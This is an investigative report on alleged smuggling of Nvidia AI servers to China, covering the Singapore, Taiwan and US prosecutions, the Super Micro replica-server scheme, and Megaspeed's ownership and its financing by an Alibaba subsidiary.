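In March 2025, Shanmugam could say only that the servers had gone to Malaysia. He saw some basis for assuming they had been sent on from there but declined to speculate, and he asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

The government's next detailed account came 20 months later and mainly concerned Megaspeed, which police began investigating the month of the raids. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs explained in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that police could not rely on companies' declarations in Singapore and needed records from the countries where the servers' journeys began and ended. It complained that Super Micro had given limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had produced little help with the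 company. Super Micro says it cooperated (Prior, 2026, Foreign Policy Journal).

The lack of foreign records is a smaller problem for the Aperia charges than for any attempt to show diversion to China. Aperia's own books in Singapore can provide evidence that it resold servers, but evidence that the servers reached China probably has to come from abroad.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore was working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). He added that Singapore had asked the United States for information and had not received all of it.

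### The Keelung case

Taiwanese prosecutors have given a more definite account of where the servers went. On 24 August 2026, the prosecutors' office in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, announced charges against nine people in a case involving 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300 GPUs. The prosecutors said 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, eight through Japan and the rest directly (The Korea Times, 2026). Officials seized the other 56 at Taiwan's border.

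One of the accused was a senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan unit, and two worked for Super Micro's. The defendants also include managers from Taiwanese firms (Focus Taiwan, *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China*, 2026). Prosecutors brought the main charges, breach of trust and document forgery, against the eight people counted in that headline. They charged the ninth in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Three defendants also face embezzlement charges.

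Insiders can help a buyer pass the checks on large orders. According to a prosecution document cited in PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, company staff must visit the site of any customer that buys more than eight high-end AI servers. Prosecutors allege that the group forged documents and staged a fake data-centre audit (Mills, 2026, *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*). In the order for 2,400 H100s that The Information reconstructed, the buyer had rented real data-centre space to satisfy Nvidia's inspection. A buyer with help inside the supplier may need much less of a disguise, since employees can tell it what inspectors will look for or vouch for a site themselves.

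Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations quickly. Super Micro described the two people from its Taiwan office as former employees. When prosecutors announced the charges, several suspects were in custody and one was at large, according to TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales*.

According to Mills, prosecutors chose these charges because breaking US chip controls is not itself a crime in Taiwan. Taiwan does license exports of strategic high-tech goods under its Foreign Trade Act, and TaiwanPlus lists "illegal exports" among the charges. But in the prosecutors' statement, as reported by the Taipei Times, the only charges against the eight main defendants are breach of trust and forgery.

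### How the offences compare

American prosecutors can charge the diversion itself. For example, the US Department of Justice announced charges on 8 December 2026 against three people for conspiring to divert technology to China (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have to charge a different offence arising from the same events.

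| | Main charge | What prosecutors must prove | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Exporting, re-exporting or transferring controlled goods without a licence | The goods needed a licence for that destination or user, and the defendant broke the rules wilfully | Up to 20 years for each violation |
| Singapore | Fraud by false representation | The defendant dishonestly gave the supplier false information, such as the name of the end user | Up to 20 years for each charge |
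| Taiwan | Breach of trust and document forgery | Someone with a duty to a company betrayed it and caused it harm, and the defendants forged documents | Prosecutors are seeking up to six years |

Singapore's statutory penalties for fraud are as severe as those under American export law, though a company convicted of fraud can only be fined. A money-laundering conviction can add as much as ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000. Taiwan's penalties are much lighter. Article 342 of its Criminal Code sets a maximum of five years for breach of trust, so a six-year sentence would presumably combine several offences.

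These laws also leave different gaps. Suppose a Singapore company intends to keep its servers when it signs the end-user statement, then receives a good offer from China a year later and ships them there. That shipment would need a US licence, but it may not be an offence under the fraud theory, because the statement was true when the company made it. The theory would also be hard to use where the supplier knew the real destination, as Brian Raymond allegedly did in the Janford case, because nobody would have deceived the supplier.

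A charge of breach of trust works well against a supplier's own employee, but it is of little use against an outside buyer who had no help from an employee. It would fit the Aperia case poorly, because prosecutors there treat the suppliers as deceived.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia has responded by regulating shipments. On 14 July 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moving them through the country, needed a strategic trade permit. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods not on Malaysia's control list. An exporter who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be misused, or used for a restricted activity, must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

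The rule came too late to cover the Aperia servers, because the charges concern purchases up to February 2025. It also came more than a year after a Malaysian official received the email in the Earthmade case about 27 servers that had gone on to a buyer in China. If the rule had been in force then, the official could have asked to see the permit.

A Malaysian company sending restricted chips to China therefore needs an American licence and a Malaysian permit. Since November 2026, it may also need an American licence to pass them to another company inside Malaysia, because the new US rule covers transfers within the country, as CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026) explains. The Malaysian notice requirement depends on exporters reporting their own suspicions, which a company prepared to lie to Dell is unlikely to do. But if it ships without a permit, Malaysian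 prosecutors can charge it under their own law without proving that it deceived a supplier.

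## The Super Micro case: a Southeast Asian buyer that passed servers on

In 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro, the Californian manufacturer. That is about eight times the value of the servers in the Earthmade case. American prosecutors allege that the buyer passed huge quantities of them to China. They have charged one of Super Micro's founders but not Super Micro itself. The case, *United States v. Liaw*, is before a federal court in Manhattan. One defendant has pleaded guilty, and the others have not yet been tried.

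### Who allegedly did what

Prosecutors unsealed the first indictment on 19 March 2026. The lead defendant is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice-president for business development. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as a general manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, while The Washington Times (2026) calls him a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

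Prosecutors call the buyer Company-1 and say only that it is based in Southeast Asia. In their account, Liaw and Chang, working closely with brokers who had customers in China, directed Company-1's executives to order servers from Super Micro as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 from there. Company-1 then had a logistics company repack the servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

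Super Micro staff allegedly knew the servers' real users were in China and used Company-1 because Super Micro could approve it as a customer. The route also gave American customs officers little reason to question the shipments, because on the first leg Super Micro was shipping to itself. Sending the servers on to China required a licence, and neither Super Micro nor the defendants had one.

### What the $2.5 billion and the $510 million cover

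In March, the Justice Department said that Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. That figure includes all the servers, wherever they ended up, but news reports often treat the whole amount as smuggled hardware. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), for example, refers to a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion of servers.

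The smaller figure, $510 million, is about a fifth of the total and covers only servers that were assembled in the United States and allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Some or all of the other four-fifths may also have left Southeast Asia, because $510 million is a minimum for a few weeks of a scheme that allegedly lasted about two years. Prosecutors may have singled out American-assembled servers because one of the charges is conspiracy to smuggle goods from the United States, which requires the goods to have been there.

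At the price in Earthmade's January 2024 order, $280,000 per server, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers holding about 14,600 GPUs. The actual totals are probably lower, because the alleged shipments included B200s, which are newer and more expensive than H100s. James Barnacle, who heads the FBI's New York office, spoke of "hundreds of servers" going to Chinese customers. If fewer than 1,000 servers made up the $510 million, they cost more than half a million dollars each on average.

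Company-1's purchases averaged about $24 million a week over the two years. From late April to mid-May 2025, servers were allegedly going to China at about $170 million a week, if that period lasted three weeks. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes the period as six weeks, which would halve the rate but does not fit the Justice Department's dates. The AI Diffusion Rule may explain the rush. It was due to apply from 15 May 2025 and would have made large exports to much of Southeast Asia harder. BIS announced only days beforehand that it would not enforce the rule.

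Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). BIS extended its controls to the A800 and H800 that same month.

### Why Company-1 passed Super Micro's checks

Company-1 was a more convincing buyer than Janford Realtor or Hao Global. It had executives and rented warehouses, its name was on the purchase orders, and the servers went to it first. A seller could have confirmed all of this and still missed the alleged lie, which was about what happened to the servers after they arrived.

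Company-1's growing purchases led Super Micro's compliance team to put shipments on hold and begin audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the March indictment. It made sense to ask whether Company-1 had space for the servers, but people involved in the scheme allegedly provided the answers. Prosecutors say Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that the company had enough data-centre space.

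Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Liaw also pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review", according to an Associated Press report in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Compliance staff who held up these orders were therefore resisting a founder and board member whose job was to win business. The account was also large enough to matter to the whole company. Company-1 had spent $2.5 billion over two years, while Fortune (2026) reports that Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, had told investors that revenue could reach $40 billion in the fiscal year.

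If the allegations are true, the compliance team noticed the right warning sign and lost the argument inside the company. A stricter customer questionnaire would have done little to fix that. Super Micro needed someone who could check Company-1's data centres without relying on its executives or on the sales staff, and stop a sale over a founder's objections. The Keelung prosecutors describe a similar weakness in Taiwan, where insiders allegedly helped to fake a data-centre audit.

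The false leases suggest that Company-1 had less data-centre space than its orders required, though it may have had some.

### The replica servers

Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for inspections by filling storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro servers. The real servers had already gone to China.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December 2025, an end-use check to see whether the exported goods were at the location declared in the paperwork. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly took some of the replicas displayed in August, put labels and serial-number stickers on them and their boxes, and repacked them in Super Micro packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men at work, and prosecutors published images from the footage along with photographs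 of the replicas.

That makes the allegation about the replicas one of the better documented in the case. But prosecutors describe the December preparations as an attempt to pass the inspection, and the attempt may not have deceived the officials.

An inspector who only counts the boxes in a warehouse can't confirm what is in them. Opening some of them would reveal a crude fake, but a good copy of a server's case looks the same from the outside as a server full of GPUs. Someone could also remove the GPUs, which account for most of a server's value, from a genuine server and leave the case behind.

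Each serial number belongs to one server, but a buyer who has received that server can print the same number on another sticker. If the number on a box matches the manufacturer's records, the inspector learns that someone had access to a genuine number, but not whether the server it belongs to is in the box. A working server can report its identity electronically and run a test program, which a hollow replica cannot do.

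A second successful inspection may add little to the first. The same replicas were allegedly used in both Super Micro's audit and the government's check, so two inspectors could have counted the same fakes four months apart and each taken the other's result as reassurance. By contrast, an early inspection of the order for 2,400 H100s that The Information reconstructed would have found real GPUs that were about to be moved.

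The inspections also came late. The $510 million of servers had allegedly reached China by mid-May, three months before Super Micro's audit and about seven months before the Commerce Department's check. An inspector who spotted the replicas immediately could not have recovered those servers, but exposing the replicas in August might have prevented later shipments.

An inspector should also question why servers are still in boxes, since a cloud operator earns nothing from a stored machine and the machine loses value as newer chips come out. Storage can innocently explain missing capacity, but stored servers are easier to fake than a working data centre because nobody expects them to be switched on. An inspector therefore needs to test some of the machines before accepting that a company's unaccounted hardware is in storage.

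### Shuwei Shao and the orders for Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment that replaced the earlier charges and added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the owner and chief executive of a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors say his company is affiliated with the Chinese military and with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Shao also allegedly owns a business that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

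Shao allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipments to China. According to the US Department of Justice, he ordered through his own companies to conceal who the servers were really for, namely Megaspeed and Chinese customers. Company-1 had allegedly hidden customers from Super Micro by claiming to be the end user. Shao's companies allegedly added another layer of concealment and helped finance the purchases.

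Jamie McDonald, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said that some of the customers had "ties to the Chinese military". The Korea Times, which carried an Agence France-Presse report, wrote that chips had allegedly gone to the military itself. A company that supplies an army may also have a civilian use for GPUs, so its military ties do not establish who used the servers or for what purpose.

Shao and Liaw had met by early January 2025, when prosecutors say they visited the manufacturer's office in California. In late February, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. The fullest published account of what followed, Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), reports that prosecutors allege Liaw kept working with Shao to obtain servers for Megaspeed and its customers in China. The article was produced with AI tools from court papers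 and news reports.

Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and said in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. At eight GPUs each, the servers would hold more than 8,000 GPUs. The alleged request does not establish that Super Micro filled the order or that the servers reached China.

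If the text is genuine and means what prosecutors say, it is strong evidence that Liaw knew the name on the order would be false. Prosecutors must still prove he knew the servers were going somewhere that required a licence. To show this, they also rely on encrypted messages in which the defendants, Company-1's executives and brokers allegedly discussed delivery locations in China.

Other messages could fit either side's account. Around 1 April 2025, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business". In July he told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for newly allocated servers and urged him to order 256 quickly. An eager salesman could have written both messages without knowing where the servers would go. The July message is harder to explain that way if Liaw knew that Shao was buying for a company Super Micro had blocked five months earlier.

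In the autumn, Liaw sent Shao a screenshot of an October 2025 *New York Times* article about Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. Shao replied with a sobbing emoji. By then both men evidently knew that Megaspeed was attracting attention, but the exchange is little evidence of what they had known in the spring.

The alleged Japanese order illustrates how little a hold on one company can achieve. Super Micro could refuse every order from Megaspeed and still receive one from another company that intended to pass the servers to Megaspeed. To enforce the hold, Super Micro would have had to find out who was going to use the servers in each large order. In this case, a senior employee allegedly knew who the user was and helped hide it.

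### What the new indictment alleges about Megaspeed

Prosecutors allege in the indictment that Megaspeed "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology to China while presenting itself as a lawful cloud business. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Gulf News, called this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation yet about the company. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to alleged chip smuggling.

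Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The indictment refers several times to an "Owner-1", whom a person familiar with the matter identified to Reuters as Alice Huang, but it does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing. Megaspeed denied any connection with the case the next day, according to Kommersant's *Megaspeed ответила на обвинения США по делу о поставках серверов Nvidia* (2026). It had earlier said that its business was lawful and that it was investigating internally.

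Company-1 and Megaspeed are apparently different companies, because Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, while Company-1 was still receiving large quantities of servers that spring. Any machines that Shao obtained for Megaspeed through other companies might not appear in Megaspeed's import records. Matching those records against the chips in its data centres would therefore not resolve the new allegations, even if every recorded import were accounted for.

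The link between the two companies also complicates Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which lists Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases. Epoch AI published the estimate in April, eight months before prosecutors connected the two companies. Servers that Company-1 bought and sent straight to China would not appear among Megaspeed's imports, so there may be no double counting. But if some hardware passed from one company to the other, Epoch AI could have counted it twice.

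Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part. The week before the new indictment, Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips. He also testified that diversion was hard to control because it probably involved a "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic reports. The alleged conspirators in this case were much closer to Nvidia, since two of them worked for Super Micro, which buys its GPUs directly from Nvidia. Nvidia said on 8 December that it was cooperating with the government.

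### The pleas and the missing defendants

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Prosecutors had charged these three counts in March, and they carry maximum sentences of 20, five and five years respectively. Sun also pleaded guilty to a fourth count, added later, concerning obstruction of justice.

Sun's plea establishes his own guilt and makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not prove that Liaw or Chang joined it. If Sun testifies, he could explain who ordered the replicas and what Liaw knew about where the servers were going, although a defence lawyer would point out that Sun has an interest in a lighter sentence.

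Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is awaiting trial. His lawyers declined to comment on the December indictment. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that could matter to his defence.

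Chang and Shao are fugitives, and American officials believe Shao is in China. Their absence could leave gaps in the evidence at Liaw's trial, because Chang allegedly managed the audits with Company-1 and Shao could say whose money paid for the servers. Jurors may have to rely on messages, bank records and Sun for much of that evidence.

### Super Micro's position

Super Micro says its people deceived it. When prosecutors announced the charges in March, the company put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun and said the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls. Liaw later resigned from the board. Liang wrote to stakeholders that he was "deeply saddened and shocked", and the company appointed an acting chief compliance officer. Its independent directors began investigating with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners.

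Super Micro dismissed several employees after an investigation and said that senior management had not known about the illicit transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. Liaw was a senior vice-president and director, so if the charges against him are true, that statement can be true only of the other senior managers. In December, Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process, which is hard to reconcile with the dismissal of several employees unless some were dismissed for lesser failings.

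Super Micro has also tried to distance itself from Megaspeed. In November it said that Megaspeed was "never a customer" (Duprey, 2026, *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal*). In December it said that it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025. Both statements can be true if Megaspeed tried to buy servers and failed, as Sun allegedly told Liaw. Even then, Megaspeed could have obtained Super Micro servers through someone else.

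The indictments partly support the company's account, because prosecutors describe its compliance team as a target of the deception. They leave open whether other managers ignored warnings about a customer whose orders had already led to holds and audits. American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, but a conviction of Liaw could increase the legal pressure on it.

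## Megaspeed: ownership, financing and business

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its owner was 7Road, a Chinese games company listed in Hong Kong. In March 2023, 7Road transferred all the shares to a company owned by Alice Huang, a businesswoman also known as Huang Le. The business was renamed Megaspeed, and Huang became its managing director. Tom's Hardware reported that Megaspeed soon became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

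The most detailed history is *康伟与黄乐的算力帝国崩塌 鸠占鹊巢后前景几何* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin. It draws on hundreds of company documents and on interviews with unnamed people close to the business. China Digital Times, a site that preserves Chinese articles against censorship, keeps a copy.

### A plan to serve Chinese demand

Several insiders told Caixin that Megaspeed set out to serve Chinese customers who were seeking computing power abroad because of US chip controls. On 14 November 2023, Megaspeed became an Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status for companies that rent out computing power on Nvidia hardware. An early business plan proposed to make it the Asia-Pacific equivalent of CoreWeave, a large American company in the same business.

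Under the plan, a Chinese cloud company would first agree on the specifications, price and quantity of the GPUs with Nvidia, then sign a lease with Megaspeed that guaranteed a minimum payment. Megaspeed would buy the hardware, install it in a data centre and maintain it. The customer would therefore make the main purchasing decisions, although Megaspeed would own the machines. If deals followed this pattern, Nvidia knew who the Chinese customers were from the start, but Megaspeed's own plan cannot prove that it did.

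Megaspeed also said in its plan that it had secured half of Nvidia's Asia-Pacific allocation in the last quarter of 2023, or nearly 3,000 servers. At the roughly $244,000 each that its Malaysian subsidiary later paid, they would have cost more than $700 million, but Megaspeed's total assets for 2023 were $32.9 million. It may have been promised the servers, but it can hardly have paid for many of them by the end of that year.

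News reports in November 2026 offered another explanation for Megaspeed's rise, alleging that Alice Huang had a relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and had helped to arrange chip-smuggling deals. Reuters could not independently verify the reports, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned and returned 11 days later. He told a congressional hearing on 1 December that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information about Nvidia.

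### The companies in the group

Swiftdata, a new Singapore company with registered capital of S$50,000, became Megaspeed's sole shareholder in November 2023. Swiftdata's only shareholder and director, a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong, also replaced Huang as Megaspeed's director. In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address to Midview City. *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) reported that an interior design firm occupied the new address. This means little by itself, since a holding company may not need an office. It is stranger that the owner of a group with billions of dollars in assets had so little capital.

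Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to 2024 accounts cited in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). The main hardware buyer was Speedmatrix, which has an office in Johor. Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix imports servers and AI chips for its own use in rented data centres (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Speedmatrix reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025 (Chuah, 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*).

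The Thai subsidiary agreed to buy $22 million of components for 85 racks of GB200 (Blackwell) servers in a Bangkok data centre. An Indonesian subsidiary, PT Megaspeed, took part in loans within the group. Affiliates in the United States and Australia date from 2024. Their only listed officer is Kai Kang, 29, whose home address in the filings is a shop in Seymour, Victoria, Australia (EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang’s Home Address* (2026)).

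These companies traded heavily with one another. Records that Reuters reviewed include about $300 million of cloud-service agreements between the Singapore and Malaysian companies, and a $44 million internal deal for 200 H200 servers. Such deals can have ordinary tax or management reasons, but they also make it easy to count the same server twice. An investigator who sees only one company's books may mistake a transfer within the group for a sale to a customer.

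### Who controlled Megaspeed

On paper, a single Singaporean has owned the whole group since November 2023. Insiders told Caixin that Kang Wei, a Chinese financier who founded the investment firm Hexi in 2010, actually ran the group. Huang joined Hexi in about 2015. According to the insiders, Tan signed the documents, while Huang handled personnel and administration and dealt with Jensen Huang. Kang Wei held no post and signed nothing. Most of the operating staff worked in China, on contracts with companies he controlled.

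One insider said that the only trace of Kang Wei in public filings might be an Australian director of PT Megaspeed who shares his surname and is said to be his nephew. This director may be Kai Kang. The insiders' account is detailed but anonymous, and people who worked at Megaspeed now have good reason to blame someone else. Kang Wei is in custody over a separate case, according to Caixin, and he and Huang have lost control of the group.

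The Singapore government has confirmed that Megaspeed's list of directors did not reliably show who ran the company. Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says she was chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" when police began investigating in 2025. Police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

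C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, examined Megaspeed's ownership in a wider study of Nvidia chips reaching China. The study used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. It also looked at ultimate beneficial owners, the people who own or control a company regardless of who is registered as its owner. C4ADS concluded that Megaspeed has a web of such owners who "may have ties" to China.

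That wording is much more cautious than the group's findings elsewhere in the study. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that it says went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also counted at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought. Its suggestion that Megaspeed's opaque ownership is a likely route to Chinese users is an inference from who may own the company. Company registers can show who holds the shares, but not who gives the orders or where a server went. C4ADS took its $4.6 billion figure for Megaspeed's imports from press reports.

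Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has any China ties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The registered owner is Singaporean, but the denial is hard to reconcile with the company's past under 7Road or with its Chinese customers and staff. If Megaspeed was under Chinese control, its purchases would have needed a US licence from November 2023 under the headquarters test. Aaron Bartnick, a technology-security official in the Biden administration, said that the company raised "many red flags", including its owners (World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a repost of a New York Times investigation).

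Caixin's sources also connect Megaspeed with people charged in the Singapore fraud case. They say Li Ming, the alleged controller of Luxuriate Your Life, managed Megaspeed's logistics as a partner rather than an employee. They also say that Aperia's managers did a lot of business with Megaspeed, and that Shi Bingzhe had a connection to one of its shareholders. If Li did manage the logistics, he probably knows where many of the servers went.

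### Alibaba's advance payments

Megaspeed's assets rose from $75 in 2022 to $32.9 million in 2023 and $2.98 billion in 2024, according to company filings cited in *Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Revenue in 2024 was $294 million, close to the $320 million forecast in the business plan. With that revenue, Megaspeed could not have bought billions of dollars of servers out of its own earnings.

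Much of the money came from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In 2024 Apex paid Megaspeed more than $2 billion in advance for computing power from about 5,000 servers, according to Caixin. That is over $400,000 per server, while Speedmatrix paid about $244,000 for each one. The difference could have covered networking equipment, data-centre space or future service. Reuters puts Apex's total advance payments at about $4.2 billion, including payments to other companies in Southeast Asia.

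The advance payments also help explain the sudden growth in assets. A customer's deposit adds to a company's assets, first as cash and then as the servers bought with it, but the company still owes the customer a service or a refund. Megaspeed could therefore report almost $3 billion of assets while having very little wealth of its own.

On 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex, which could claim them if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. Cheong and Liang found the pledge still active on 11 November 2026. Some accounts describe the arrangement as a loan, but the pledge would fit equally well if Apex were a customer securing its deposits.

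Culper Research, an American short seller, had drawn attention to the Apex connection in May 2026, alleging that Alibaba had secretly financed Megaspeed's chip purchases with billions of dollars. Culper stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, so it had an interest in making the connection look damaging. The corporate records and the later Reuters documents support its claim that Alibaba's money reached Megaspeed, but they do not show that any chips went to China. Benzinga reports that Culper also attributed more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year to Chinese demand met through illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries. That figure combines smuggling with demand that Chinese companies could meet by renting computers abroad.

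### Hardware orders that match Apex's contracts

Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 with a combined value of $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest of them and warns that the total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. The total therefore does not measure revenue or hardware delivered.

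Caixin separately lists eight batches of computing power that Apex had ordered by mid-2025, measured in petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. A server with eight H100s or H200s is rated at 7.912 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, and one of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks is rated at 180. Dividing Apex's orders by these speeds always gives a whole number of machines, and most of the results exactly match entries in the Reuters records.

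| Apex order | Petaflops | Machines needed | Matching entry in the Reuters records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third batch | 8,608 | 1,088 servers | Speedmatrix order for 1,088 H100 servers, $265 million |
| Fourth batch | 18,688 | 2,362 servers | Speedmatrix order for 2,362 H100 servers, $578 million |
| Sixth batch | 6,456 | 816 servers | Speedmatrix order for 816 H200 servers, later 818, about $199 million |
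| Seventh batch | 17,786 | 2,248 servers | Speedmatrix order for 2,248 H200 servers, $547 million |
| Eighth batch | 79,200 | 440 racks | Apex deposit for 440 systems, $1.52 billion |
| Ninth batch | 110,700 | 615 racks | Apex deposit for 615 modules, $2.12 billion |
| Supplementary agreement, $1.1 billion | 44,820 | 249 racks | Speedmatrix order for 249 GB300 modules, $804 million |

The matches are strong evidence that Speedmatrix bought hardware to fill particular Apex orders, as the business plan had proposed. They also suggest that, at least on paper, a large part of Megaspeed's hardware already had a customer. The second and fifth batches work out to 1,688 and 1,436 servers, which brings the total for the six server batches to 9,638 servers, or about 77,000 GPUs.

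A matching contract does not prove that a server was installed or that Apex used it. A former employee told Caixin that large sums passed quickly through Megaspeed's accounts, and that staff signed some contracts to give earlier payments a commercial explanation. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or who used the equipment. The two news organisations may have seen papers from the same source, in which case the agreement between their reports would be weak evidence that the papers are accurate.

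The supplier for the largest orders was Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership links to Inspur. The United States blacklisted Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, in 2023. Nvidia said it had no plans to supply Aivres and was still finishing its checks on the company, according to AsiaOne. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud operator, had a Chinese customer, so Nvidia had reason to question both the buyer and the supplier about their Chinese connections.

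### Why a customer might pay for the hardware

A customer can have good reasons to finance a cloud operator. GPUs were scarce, and a young company with few assets would have struggled to borrow enough from a bank to buy thousands of servers. By paying early, the customer can reserve machines and perhaps get a lower rent. It then takes security over the equipment in case the operator fails. Some of the Reuters records fit this explanation, including monthly service agreements with Apex worth about $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024 and the refund of a $50 million deposit.

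The same terms would suit a company that could not legally buy the chips itself because it had a Chinese parent and no US licence. The operator looks more like an owner in name only as the customer pays a larger share of the hardware's cost. Apex's deposits for the eighth and ninth batches came to about $3.45 million per rack. Speedmatrix's GB300 order cost about $3.78 million per rack, including $136 million of additional components across the order. At that price, Apex's deposits would have covered roughly nine-tenths of the hardware's cost.

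Who controlled the machines is therefore more informative than who paid for them. If Megaspeed decided where they went, kept them running and bore the loss when one failed, it was operating a cloud business with unusually generous funding from a customer. Apex was much closer to being the buyer if it could have the machines moved or handed over. Under the pledge, Apex would probably have needed a US licence to take possession of the restricted servers, but it could have avoided this by having them sold to a permitted buyer and keeping the proceeds.

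Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions, and disputes the decision to blacklist it along with Megaspeed on 23 November 2026.

### Offices, data centres and denials

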